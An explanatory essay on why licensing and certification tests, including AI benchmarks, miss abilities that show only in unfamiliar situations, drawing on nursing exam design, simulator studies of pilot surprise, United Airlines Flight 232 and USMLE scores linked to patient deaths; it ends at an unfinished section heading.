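# Why Credentialing Tests Can Miss Capabilities That Appear Only in Novel Situations

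## How credentialing tests are built and why unfamiliar situations drop out

A credentialing test is used to license, certify or clear a person for a kind of work. Examples include bar exams, pilots' check flights and driving tests. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is also a credentialing test when a company or a regulator uses the result to clear an AI system for some use. In the United States, a license is a government's permission to practice an occupation, and practicing without one is illegal. A certificate usually comes from a professional board and shows a more advanced level of skill. The two categories overlap, however. For example, the measurement researcher Mark Raymond points out that public school teachers often need a certificate by law, and that some states will not license a radiologic technologist who has not passed a nominally voluntary test. Margolis,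 Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates of more than 1,100 licensed professions in the United States, covering roughly 30% of its workers.

All these tests exist to protect the public from people who lack minimum competence. An exam can sample only a small part of the work, and exam makers mostly choose situations that practitioners meet often, but the license covers the rest of the work too. Extrapolation is the step from a test score to a claim about performance in conditions the test did not sample, and it can go wrong in two directions.

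Familiar conditions are situations like those a candidate trained on or expects in the test. AI researchers call them "in-distribution". A situation is novel, or "out-of-distribution", when it differs from training in a way that matters to the method the candidate uses. Different wallpaper doesn't make a new ward novel for a nurse, but infusion pumps that count in different units may well do so. Novelty therefore depends on the candidate. A breech birth is ordinary work for an experienced midwife but a novel emergency for a nurse who has spent ten years in orthopedics.

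A capability is something a candidate can do under some range of conditions. An exam records only a performance, which is what one candidate did with one set of questions on one day. Illness can push the performance below the capability, and a leaked question can push it above. Novel situations create a different gap, because even a healthy, honest candidate leaves no record of a skill that no question called for. A hidden weakness is a failure in novel situations that a passing score under familiar conditions does not show, and it harms the patient or passenger who relied on the license. A latent capability is something a person or system can do under some conditions but that tests have not yet brought out. It may belong to someone who failed the exam, or to an AI system whose makers do not know what it can do.

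### From a survey of practice to a pass mark

American exam makers follow a common rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education, the council has published it since 1966 together with two other bodies, which represent American psychologists and education researchers. The 2014 edition is free to read. The *Standards* advises makers of licensing exams to survey members of the profession about what practitioners have to know and do, and to build the exam on the answers. Measurement specialists call such a survey a practice analysis.

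A good published example is the practice analysis for the NCLEX-RN, the exam that registered nurses take in the United States and Canada. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) repeats this survey every three years. For the *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025), ten registered nurses drew up a list of 149 activities, using activity logs from newly licensed nurses, job descriptions and the panel's own knowledge. NCSBN split the list over six survey forms, so that nobody rated more than 25 activities, and e-mailed them to 23,747 nurses who had recently passed the exam. The nurses reported how often they performed each activity on their form, from "0 times" to "5 times or more", and rated its importance for the client's safety from 1 to 5. After removing people who did not qualify, NCSBN had usable answers from 16.5% of the sample. This rate is low, but a follow-up survey of nurses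 who had not replied produced similar ratings.

Exam makers use the ratings to write a blueprint, which NCSBN calls a test plan, that lists the content categories and the share of the exam each one gets. Margolis and her co-authors stress that the survey does not dictate the exam, and that developers still have to judge what the format can assess. But the ratings set the proportions, and they also serve as the evidence if anyone later challenges the content.

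Writers then produce questions, or "items", to fill the blueprint. Since the 1960s most have been multiple-choice, because a candidate can answer many of them in a few hours and a machine can score them accurately. Writers usually phrase an item as a small practice problem, such as choosing among four next steps for a patient with certain symptoms, and remove odd wording and formats. Test makers commonly try out new items, often as unscored questions in a live exam, so statisticians can see how hard each one is and whether strong candidates do better on it than weak ones.

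The last step is setting the pass mark. In a widely used procedure, experts imagine a barely competent practitioner, estimate the chance that this person would answer each item correctly, and add up the estimates. If the estimates average 75% on a 200-item exam, the pass mark is 150. The mark applies to the total score, so a candidate can make up for any wrong answer with a right one elsewhere.

### Where the unfamiliar drops out

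The survey excludes some unfamiliar situations before anyone writes a question, because a situation that no practitioner has met cannot appear in an activity log. NCSBN tries to reduce this problem by interviewing nursing leaders about coming changes. Exam boards can also react to events. When guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the makers of the American medical licensing exam reviewed the related items. Both measures depend on somebody having noticed the change.

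Rare situations get onto the list but carry little weight. The nurses in the survey had worked as registered nurses for 6.6 months on average. If a crisis strikes a typical nurse once in ten years, only about one in twenty of them would have met it in that time, or some 35 of the roughly 650 who rated any one activity. The importance rating is meant to correct for this, since a nurse can see that something is critical without having done it, but the correction is weak in NCSBN's results. Across all respondents, average importance ranged only from 3.35 to 4.91, a ratio of about one and a half, while average frequency ranged from 0.59 to 4.88, a ratio of about eight. Any formula that multiplied the two would mostly follow frequency. The activities ranked lowest on both measures generally belonged to specialized areas of nursing.

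Even if a few unfamiliar questions survive this process, they can do little to separate candidates. Suppose an exam has 200 items, 2 of which present unfamiliar situations. Candidates A and B know the ordinary material equally well and would each get 80% of it right. They differ only in how well they handle unfamiliar situations, which is the ability we want to know about. A would get 20% of those items right, and B would get 80%.

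| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points on 198 ordinary items | 158.4 | 158.4 |
| Expected points on 2 unfamiliar items | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Expected total | 158.8 | 160.0 |
| Chance variation in the total (one standard deviation) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Chance of reaching a pass mark of 150 | about 95% | about 97% |

Scores vary by chance, depending on which questions appear. If a candidate knows 80% of the material and each of the 200 items is drawn from it independently, the standard deviation of the total score is the square root of 200 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 5.7 points. The expected gap of 1.2 points between A and B is about a fifth of that. If both sit the exam, B finishes ahead only about 53% of the time, A about 42%, and they tie in the rest. For the expected gap to reach two standard deviations, the exam would need about 19 unfamiliar items, nearly a tenth of its length.

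The information about unfamiliar situations is still in the candidates' answers, but the other items outweigh it in the total score. On the two unfamiliar items alone, B would get both right 64% of the time and A only 4% of the time. A separate score for these items would usually distinguish A from B, but A and B are extreme cases. Candidates who would get 40% and 60% right would each score one out of two in 48% of sittings, and the examiner would usually learn little from the separate score. Margolis and colleagues note that scores on small subdivisions of an exam generally rest on few questions, have low reliability and may point a candidate to the wrong weakness.

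Pretesting can remove questions about unfamiliar situations from an exam altogether. Statisticians check each item by correlating it with the score on the rest of the exam. A low correlation means that strong candidates do little better on the item than weak ones, and a common rule of thumb flags items below about 0.2. Most flagged items have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, but the check can also flag a sound item that measures something the rest of the exam does not. Suppose a typical item correlates at 0.30 with the rest of the exam, and skill in unfamiliar situations correlates at 0.5 with ordinary mastery. An equally well-made item testing that skill would then correlate at about 0.15, and a reviewer could not tell it from a badly written question by the correlation alone.

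Reviewers do not have to delete an item that correlates weakly with the rest of the exam, and content experts can insist on keeping one they believe in. But there is still pressure to delete such items, because coefficient alpha, the most common index of an exam's reliability, rises with the average correlation among items. When skill in unfamiliar situations closely tracks ordinary mastery, an item testing that skill survives but adds little, because the rest of the exam already predicts the answer. Such an item is most informative, and most likely to be deleted, when the two skills are only weakly related.

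An unfamiliar item that passes statistical screening soon becomes familiar. Exam makers reuse items, partly because good ones are expensive and partly because repeated items let them put different versions of an exam on one scale. Candidates remember items and talk about them, and some steal them. In a 2006 case that Margolis and her co-authors recount, a proctor caught an employee of a bar-exam preparation company trying to carry questions out on scratch paper, and the investigation that followed uncovered about 100 stolen items. Honest teaching also makes items familiar, because once a school knows that a certain odd case comes up, it teaches the case, and next year's candidates meet it as routine. The item may still be a good test of knowledge, but it no longer tests what a candidate does without preparation. Makers of novelty tests for AI systems face the same problem.

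### From a score to a claim about practice

Whether this makes an exam bad depends on what people conclude from its scores. Specialists now apply the term "validity" to an interpretation of scores, not to the test itself. The psychologist Samuel Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. Construct under-representation occurs when a test covers too little of its construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. A driving test held only on dry roads has this problem if people read the result as a measure of driving skill. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something else, such as reading speed in a test of driving.

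Reducing one of the two failures can worsen the other, because an examiner who adds unfamiliar tasks to cover more of the construct also adds noise from their unfamiliarity. This noise is measurable. A chapter on validity by Michael Kane, Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane in Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's handbook on credentialing exams, *Testing in the Professions* (2017), cites two studies of performance tasks in the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Candidates in these studies improved clearly over the first several tasks of a session. The likely cause is that they were getting used to the format, since their clinical skill is unlikely to have improved much in that time.

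Michael Kane's contribution was to treat validity as an argument that someone has to state explicitly and then challenge. For a licensing exam, the argument has four steps. One example is a nursing candidate who gives 158 correct answers.

1. Scoring: the answer key turns the candidate's responses into the number 158. The support for this link is expert agreement on the key.
2. Generalization: 158 on this version of the exam stands for a level of mastery that other versions, with other questions, would also have shown. Statistics on reliability support it.
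3. Extrapolation: mastery in the exam stands for the ability to use the same knowledge, skill and judgment with patients.
4. Decision: the candidate is above the pass mark and gets the license. Supporting this link takes evidence that the knowledge is critical for practice and that the mark is neither too high nor too low.

The argument fails if any link breaks, so Kane advises examiners to scrutinize the most doubtful link most closely. Extrapolation is a strong candidate. The chapter calls the extent to which scores reflect ability in practice "questionable", because test tasks are simplified and taken out of context. The evidence for extrapolation is mostly indirect. The practice survey shows that the content matters, and reviewers have looked for reasons why scores might mislead and found none that seem serious. Direct checks are difficult because people who fail are not allowed to practice,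 so nobody can observe how they would have done. Researchers can still compare people who passed with high scores to those who passed with low ones, and in medicine they have linked licensing scores to patients' outcomes. Even generalization has a weakness, since exam programs rarely test the same people twice.

Extrapolating from exam results to unfamiliar situations takes two steps. The practice survey supports the first, from exam questions to ordinary practice. The blueprint does not support the second, from ordinary practice to situations outside the survey, because it leaves those situations out. A defender of the exam can fairly answer that no one claimed it did. Kane and his co-authors say explicitly that the inference is one-sided. Someone who cannot apply the knowledge to simplified problems will probably struggle with real ones, but success on simplified problems does not ensure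 success on complex ones. On this reading, a license certifies necessary knowledge and does not predict any individual's later work.

The legal effect of the license is much broader than that reading. Margolis and colleagues compare it with a driver's license, which allows a new driver to drive in heavy city traffic even though that may be unwise. Likewise, a state medical license doesn't limit the kinds of cases a doctor may treat. Employers and patients see the license but not the careful argument behind it.

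### Near and far transfer

The risk in the unsupported part of the extrapolation depends on how well people can use what they learned in one setting to perform, or to learn, in another. Psychologists call this transfer. Transfer is near when the two settings are similar and far when they differ substantially. For most of the twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all, partly because they meant different things by "far". To sort this out, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a taxonomy in 2002 that describes a case of transfer by its content and its context.

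Content covers what the person learned (a fixed procedure or a general principle), what change in performance the researcher looks for, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The memory demand is lighter when the person only has to carry out a method than when they must first notice that it applies. Context has six dimensions: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the mode, such as writing or handling objects. A case can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others.

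A nursing exam and a night shift two years later draw on the same field of knowledge but differ in nearly every other way. The nurse works on a ward instead of in a test center, among colleagues and a frightened family instead of in silence, and with hands and equipment instead of on a screen. A multiple-choice question also lists the right action among its options, which reduces the memory demand of recognizing what kind of problem it is, the step that novel situations make harder. A licensing exam can therefore test near transfer from the classroom, while granting a license on the result assumes considerably farther transfer.

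A test can resemble the teaching so closely that it no longer gives evidence of transfer. Wu, Wang and Sang (2026) present their own pilot study as a warning about this in *When assessment alignment masks generalizability*. Eight instructors taught nephrology, the medicine of the kidneys, to 126 fifth-year medical students at a Chinese university, each teaching one class through research projects and another through ordinary lectures. The project classes scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point exam. But 30 of the points were for research design, which only the project classes had practiced, in small projects closely resembling the exam tasks. Without that part, the advantage fell to 3.8 points. None of the tasks tested far transfer, so it is unknown how much of the remaining advantage would appear in unfamiliar work, and Wu and her colleagues decline to claim that the teaching improved research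 skill. The exact score differences also need caution because the part-scores printed for the lecture classes add up to 66.2, while their stated total is 75.3.

### Why exam makers accept the gap

People who build licensing exams know most of this, but they accept it for reasons that are hard to dismiss, chiefly reliability. A pass or a fail can decide a career, and the *Standards* state that for such tests "the consistency of decisions on whether to certify is of primary importance". Many short, similar, independent questions make those decisions more consistent. Unfamiliar problems tend to be long, so a candidate can attempt only a few, and the result depends heavily on which ones came up.

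Fairness to candidates is another reason to leave unfamiliar situations out. A question that is new to one candidate may match a case another handled last month, which gives the second candidate an advantage that comes from past experience rather than skill. Familiar formats and a published blueprint let everyone prepare for the same test. There is also no data on how hard a newly written question is, which makes it difficult to show that this year's exam was no harder than last year's.

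The need to defend exams in court also favors familiar situations. NCSBN describes its task as preparing "psychometrically sound and legally defensible" exams, and the practice survey is a large part of the defense. An exam board can justify a question about infection control with the ratings of several hundred working nurses. It would have little such evidence for a question about something that almost no nurse has met. Margolis and her co-authors warn that a program whose content does not match the demands of practice runs a significant legal risk. They also describe a Utah case in which the licensing board ordered a woman to stop braiding hair in an African style. The court sided with her because the service lay beyond the board's interest in protecting the public.

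Testing mostly routine material also has a substantive defense. Most emergencies involve familiar elements, and a nurse who does not know normal doses will not improvise a safe one. If skill in unfamiliar situations follows closely from mastery of routine ones, candidates like A and B, who are equal on the routine but far apart on the unfamiliar, will be uncommon. A long exam on routine material will then sort people nearly as well as an exam on unfamiliar situations could. How often such pairs occur is an empirical question, and the answer may differ among nurses, drivers and machines. Where a mistake can kill at once, credentialing bodies already spend more to make tests more realistic. The chapter by Kane and his co-authors in Davis-Becker and Buckendahl gives surgeons and airline pilots as examples, and the pilots' test may include landing a plane in a simulator.

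## Airline pilots: emergencies without warning and one no manual covered

Unlike nurses, who pass a licensing exam once, airline pilots must keep passing tests throughout their careers. In a recurrent check, usually every six or twelve months, the pilot flies a set list of maneuvers in a simulator while an examiner watches, including emergencies such as an engine failure during takeoff. The examiner knows the correct response to each emergency and how far the aircraft may stray from its proper speed, height and heading. A pilot who misses the standard must retrain and retake the check before carrying passengers again.

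The candidate does the job itself in a copy of the cockpit, so the result is much better evidence of how they will handle ordinary flying than a multiple-choice score would be. Regulators keep the scenarios standard for the same reasons that makers of licensing exams give, consistency and fairness. A fixed list also ensures that nobody flies for years without practicing an engine failure.

But pilots know what is coming in the check. Most have flown the same scenarios before, and airlines often run training sessions in the same predictable form. The Flight Safety Foundation, an accident-prevention nonprofit, has noted that pilots regularly practice engine failures, engine fires, depressurizations and major system malfunctions, but the crews in fatal accidents around 2010 mostly met highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed them.

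### The same emergencies, unannounced

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to know why crews in several accidents had failed to use skills they had practiced many times. With two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, he tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator and published the results in 2013. The pilots faced three emergencies: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift; wind shear close to the ground, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft down; and an engine failure on takeoff.

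All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came as they do in training. When Casner and his colleagues presented the same emergencies in forms the pilots had not met before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* later described the same result as slower responses and less correct use of the procedures.

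Every pilot got full marks in the routine version, so an examiner could not have used the result to predict which pilots would struggle later. The pilots could fly the maneuvers, since they had just done so. The unfamiliar version also required them to notice that a stall or a wind shear had begun and decide how to respond. In a scheduled drill, pilots know both in advance. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognize an emergency in its many forms, and that the usual drills leave this out.

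The experiment is small and covers one type of aircraft. It also cannot show whether the pilots had trouble because the unexpected events confused them, frightened them, or both, since Casner and his colleagues took no physiological measurements and did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

### One stall, expected and unexpected

A Dutch experiment came closer to isolating surprise. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, recover from the same simulated stall twice. They first briefed the pilots for 20 minutes on the recovery procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends. The pilot switches off the autopilot and automatic throttle, pushes the nose down until the stall warnings stop, levels the wings, and only then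 adds thrust as needed and returns to the intended path. Each pilot practiced on eight upsets (situations in which the aircraft has left its normal range of attitude or speed), four of which were stalls.

The test stall began with a strong tailwind that took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator quietly adjusted the trim to raise the nose. In the expected version, the experimenters told the pilot the stall would come at a certain landmark. In the surprise version, they pretended the stall exercises were over and the next part would deal with illusions of motion. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate any sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, which drew the pilot's eyes away from the instruments. Half the pilots flew the surprise version first, and the rest flew it second.

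The experimenters checked four points of the procedure against the simulator's data.

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when the stall surprised them |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose, without a strong roll or rudder input at the same time | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
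| Lower the nose promptly and for long enough to avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All four differences are statistically significant, though the one for the second stall warning is only barely so. No pilot did better on these points when surprised, and 14 of the 20 did worse. The surprised pilots also took about twice as long to react, 4.1 seconds compared with 2.0. Part of that delay comes from the distraction, because a pilot reading a scale next to the throttles cannot see the airspeed fall.

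Still, every pilot recovered from the stall both times, and none came near a critical safety limit. The pilots lost about 1,690 feet on average when surprised and 1,510 feet when they expected the stall. An examiner who looked only at whether the aircraft was flying safely again might have passed everyone. Even with a warning, the pilots met only 46 of the 80 possible points, compared with 20 without one. Landman and colleagues accept that their short session did not make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect a pilot against surprise. That possibility is the best defense of the ordinary drill, and the experiment does not rule it out.

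### Why surprise might hurt

Landman and colleagues explain the drop with the idea of a "frame", a mental structure that stores related knowledge and procedures together. In their account, one frame is active at a time and shapes how a person interprets new information. If the information fits the frame, the right procedure comes to mind easily. If it does not, the person has to work out what is going on and switch to another frame, which takes time and attention. Stress makes the switch harder, and people who fail to make it may become confused or settle on another wrong frame.

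A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame in mind. A pilot who has just heard about illusions of motion has a different frame, in which an odd feeling of pitching up is the expected result of the exercise. One participant said afterward that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". The account also fits Casner's result, since a pilot in a scheduled drill starts with the right frame.

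Psychologists separate surprise from startle, the bodily jolt that follows something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. An aircraft that slowly drifts off course can surprise pilots without startling them. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure how much each impairs mental performance. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a shift of heavy cargo, a lightning strike and two uneventful flights. During each flight the pilots heard a series of digits and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Pilots who reported more startle responded to the digits more slowly. Reported surprise was not significantly linked to response speed.

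If switching frames uses up attention, surprised pilots should also have been slower, so this result counts somewhat against the frame account. It isn't decisive because the experiment measured spare capacity for a side task, not whether the pilots chose the right procedure. A pilot can answer every digit on time while misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing. Chen and colleagues also want better ways to induce surprise in experiments, and five of their eight scenarios required no special response from the pilot at the controls.

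### Practice with more variety

The frame account suggests that pilots should practice finding the right frame, and researchers in the Netherlands tested this in 2018 with another 20 airline pilots. All flew a simulated light twin-engine propeller aircraft, unlike the jets they flew at work. In 14 runs, they practiced takeoffs with an engine failure and low passes over a runway with either a failed engine or a failed rudder. Ten pilots knew before each run what would fail, and they repeated the same failure several times in a row. The other ten had a mixed program in which the wind, the timing and the failed side kept changing. Before each new pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what it was between the two runs.

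The main test combined failures that the pilots had practiced separately. Soon after takeoff, the right engine faded to 40% of its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Landing is then dangerous because the good engine pushes the aircraft to one side, and the control surfaces can't hold it straight below about 80 knots. A pilot who feels the aircraft sinking will want to add power, which makes the sideways push stronger. The safe options are to land fast, come down steeply with little power, or reduce power on the good engine. Neither group had practiced such a landing.

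Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because each group had only ten pilots. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%.

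The researchers also had both groups land in a moderate crosswind with a rudder failure that the pilots had been told about in advance. The two groups handled it equally well before and after the practice. A check made up of announced maneuvers like this one would have rated them the same. Experiments with medical students have found a similar pattern, in which groups score the same on familiar tests but differ on new ones.

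In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. Varied practice made no significant difference to how fast pilots found the fault or how surprised they felt. The varied program seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves under uneven thrust, which they could apply when the failures came in a new combination, but not a general skill in handling the unexpected. With only ten pilots in each group, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

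It is unclear how long the advantage lasts, because the test came almost immediately after the practice. There is some reason to doubt that it lasts long. In *Startle Effect Management* (2018), researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM taught 40 KLM pilots a short routine to use after an unexpected event. The pilots got better at behaviors such as collecting information, and classroom teaching worked better when simulator practice followed it. But the researchers concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the training to stay effective.

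All of these experiments took place in simulators, where pilots expect something to happen and cannot die. David Woods, who studies complex human-machine systems at Ohio State University, has found that pilots tend to respond faster in a simulator than in a real aircraft. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that a simulator response of 5 to 10 seconds might double in real flight. Simulator studies may therefore understate the delay that surprise causes. Still, abnormal events happen aboard aircraft every day and rarely lead to accidents, so ordinary training and checks must prepare most crews well enough for most of what they meet.

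### What regulators changed

The 2009 crashes of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo and Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic led regulators to require more training in preventing and recovering from upsets. The U.S. deadline for the new stall training was March 12, 2019. The training needs simulators that behave realistically well beyond the angle at which a wing stalls. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, operators may use a simulator without this upgrade only to practice the approach to a stall. To practice a recovery, pilots may have to keep flying past warnings that they should obey at once in an airliner.

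Regulators began to address surprise along with this training. The FAA recommended including it in upset training in 2015. In the European Union, according to NLR, airlines must address startle and surprise in upset training, in courses on cockpit teamwork, and in evidence-based training. Evidence-based training draws its scenarios from data on real flights and accidents, and instructors assess broad competencies such as decision making instead of checking whether pilots can perform set maneuvers. The International Civil Aviation Organization's 2013 manual on it recommends varying the type and timing of events, much as the Dutch experiment did. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the European and American provisions on surprise as part of the framework for upset training.

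Checks have changed less, and mostly at airlines that chose to change them. European rules adopted in 2020 let airlines with an approved evidence-based program assess pilots within it instead of through the traditional checks. Since 1990 the FAA has offered a voluntary alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program, in which examiners can judge a crew over a whole simulated flight. Airlines that use neither still check pilots on a list of standard maneuvers. Examiners who wanted to grade how pilots handle surprise would also face the exam makers' problem with reused questions, because crews would tell each other what to expect.

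### United Airlines Flight 232

Even varied practice uses failures that somebody has thought of. On July 19, 1989, the crew of a United Airlines DC-10 faced a failure that the aircraft's makers, its operator and the FAA had all considered too unlikely to need a procedure. This account is based on *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

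The aircraft was flying from Denver to Chicago at 37,000 feet with 296 people aboard when a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart. A DC-10 pilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail through three independent hydraulic systems, with no mechanical backup. Any one of the three is enough to fly and land. Debris from the engine cut the lines of two systems in the tail, and the breakup tore away parts of the third, which that engine powered. The fluid drained out and the control surfaces stopped moving. The manufacturer had earlier satisfied the FAA that no single engine failure would endanger the aircraft, so the DC-10 had itself passed a kind of credentialing test despite a hidden weakness.

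The crew had passed their tests too. The captain had nearly 30,000 hours with United, about 7,200 of them in the DC-10, and had completed a proficiency check less than three months earlier. The closest emergency the crew had trained for in the simulator was the loss of two hydraulic systems, which left one working.

Within moments of the failure, the aircraft went into a descending right turn and did not respond to the controls. The captain reduced power on the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines.

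Uneven thrust swings the nose to one side, and the shape of the wings then makes the aircraft roll and turn. Changing the power on both engines makes the aircraft climb or descend, but only through a slow oscillation called the phugoid. When an aircraft with fixed controls flies too slowly, it sinks, picks up too much speed, climbs and slows down again. In a large jet each cycle takes about a minute. Pilots normally damp it with the elevator on the tail, without noticing. The crew of Flight 232 could damp it only with small, well-timed changes in thrust, which could take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect.

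One passenger, an off-duty United instructor and training check airman for the DC-10, offered to help. The captain invited him to the cockpit at once and soon gave him the throttles, so that the captain and first officer could keep working the flight controls. The damaged aircraft kept pulling to the right, so the instructor had to set the two engines differently, using one hand for each lever. The crew had reached United's maintenance center by radio, but it could suggest nothing they did not already know.

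About 44 minutes after the engine failed, they reached a closed runway at Sioux City, Iowa. They could not slow down to land because the damage had fixed the aircraft's natural speed, and they came in at about 215 knots, sinking 1,620 feet per minute. Roughly 100 feet above the ground, the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. The wing hit first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 111 people, and another passenger died of injuries a month later, but 184 survived.

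### Why the maneuver could not be taught

After the accident, the NTSB had the flight reenacted in a DC-10 simulator to find out whether crews could learn to land an aircraft in this condition. Engineers programmed the simulator to match the damaged aircraft and checked its behavior against the flight recorder data. Airline captains, instructors and the manufacturer's test pilots then tried to land it. They could control the speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The board called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event". It concluded that the maneuver was "not trainable" and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway.

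Training works when trainees can connect what they did with what happened. In this maneuver, the effect of an action arrived up to 40 seconds later, mixed with the effects of several others, so a good landing taught the pilot little about how to make the next one. The outcome was also too random for the maneuver to work as a test, since a strong crew might crash and a weaker one might land safely. The simulator also reproduced only one pattern of damage. The pilots' experience produced some general advice, which the manufacturer sent to all DC-10 operators. The FAA also ordered a change to the hydraulic system, which protected passengers better than any drill could have.

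Engineers at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California then tried to make thrust-only flight manageable. Like the board, they found in tests that a pilot working the throttles by hand can hold a rough course but cannot count on landing safely. So they wrote software that continuously adjusted the engines in response to the pilot's commands, damping the phugoid with small, well-timed changes that are hard to make by hand. A NASA pilot landed an F-15 fighter this way in 1993, and an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, landed safely in another test flight in August 1995. These aircraft had a latent ability to land on thrust alone, which appeared only when a computer controlled the throttles.

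### Ability, luck and the man in first class

The NTSB judged that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations", and the simulator trials support this, because skilled pilots who knew exactly what had failed still could not land reliably. The crew had to find out what had failed, invent a method and apply it, all within 44 minutes. Psychologists use the term adaptive expertise for the ability to do routine work efficiently and also devise new methods when the routines fail. Flight 232 is a clear example of this ability, but much weaker evidence about what produces it, because nobody can repeat the actual emergency with a different crew.

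The few comparable flights ended differently. In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 lost all its hydraulic power, and its crew kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people. In 2003 a missile struck an Airbus cargo plane over Baghdad and drained its hydraulic systems, and the three men aboard landed it using only engine thrust, without an instructor to help. The aircraft and the damage differed, so the outcomes can't be used to compare the crews' skill. But the Baghdad landing shows that the board's verdict on the damaged DC-10 does not apply to every airliner.

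The crew at Sioux City had both good and bad luck. They approached over flat country in daylight with good visibility, and the local emergency services had held a drill a month before. But a wing dropped in the last seconds of the approach, too late for a change in thrust to correct it. If the plane had touched down at a slightly different point in its oscillation, more or fewer people might have survived.

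The instructor's presence was also partly luck, but his contribution took skill. He had almost 3,000 hours in the DC-10 but only 79 as its captain, and no standard training covered this emergency. By many accounts, though, he had tried steering with the throttles alone in a simulator, on his own initiative, after the Japan Airlines crash of 1985. If so, the emergency was less novel for him than for the other three men. He also knew from practicing landings without flaps or slats, the wing surfaces that normally let an aircraft fly slowly, that he would have to control the descent with power. He was applying what he had learned from a practiced emergency to a new one, much as the Dutch pilots did after varied practice.

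His presence also freed the others to fly, talk to the ground and prepare the cabin. No proficiency check measures what a crew can do with an extra expert aboard, but the captain had to accept his offer of help. The NTSB saw the four men's cooperation as a sign of the value of United's decade of training in cockpit teamwork, though it had no similar crew without that training to compare them with. Unlike landing on thrust alone, teamwork is something an airline can practice and an examiner can watch in any scenario, including predictable ones.

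## Medical students and doctors: licensing exams and tests of new learning

Researchers can compare doctors' exam scores with what happened later, because hospital deaths are common and regulators keep records of the doctors they discipline. They can hardly do the same for pilots, because airline accidents are so rare. Most of the medical comparisons favor the ordinary exam.

### Exam scores and hospital deaths

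Most doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' scores with their patients' deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019. The 150,907 patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung disease that blocks the airways). They were treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals, and 4,021 of them (2.7%) died in the hospital. The researchers averaged each doctor's scores on the three Steps and adjusted for the patients' age, race and other illnesses, and for how many such patients the doctor and the hospital treated.

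Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's average score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%). One standard deviation separates a doctor in the middle of the range from one who scored higher than about 84% of the others. If 27 in every 1,000 patients die under the first doctor, about 25 would die under the second. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because the data exclude people who failed the exam and so never treated patients.

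The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops the exam, ran this study. An earlier analysis of the same records, by a team that included two of the same researchers, put the reduction at 5.5%. The two analyses agree, so the result does not depend on the statistical method, but the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

Abulela and colleagues also estimated that about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying lay between doctors, 12% between hospitals, and the rest between patients. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that exam scores account for only about 2% of the differences between doctors, though some of those differences may arise because some doctors' patients are sicker than the records show. At equal scores, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger difference than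 the one associated with a standard deviation of exam score. A hospital that hires doctors with high scores should expect only a small benefit in patients' survival.

### Exam marks and later sanctions

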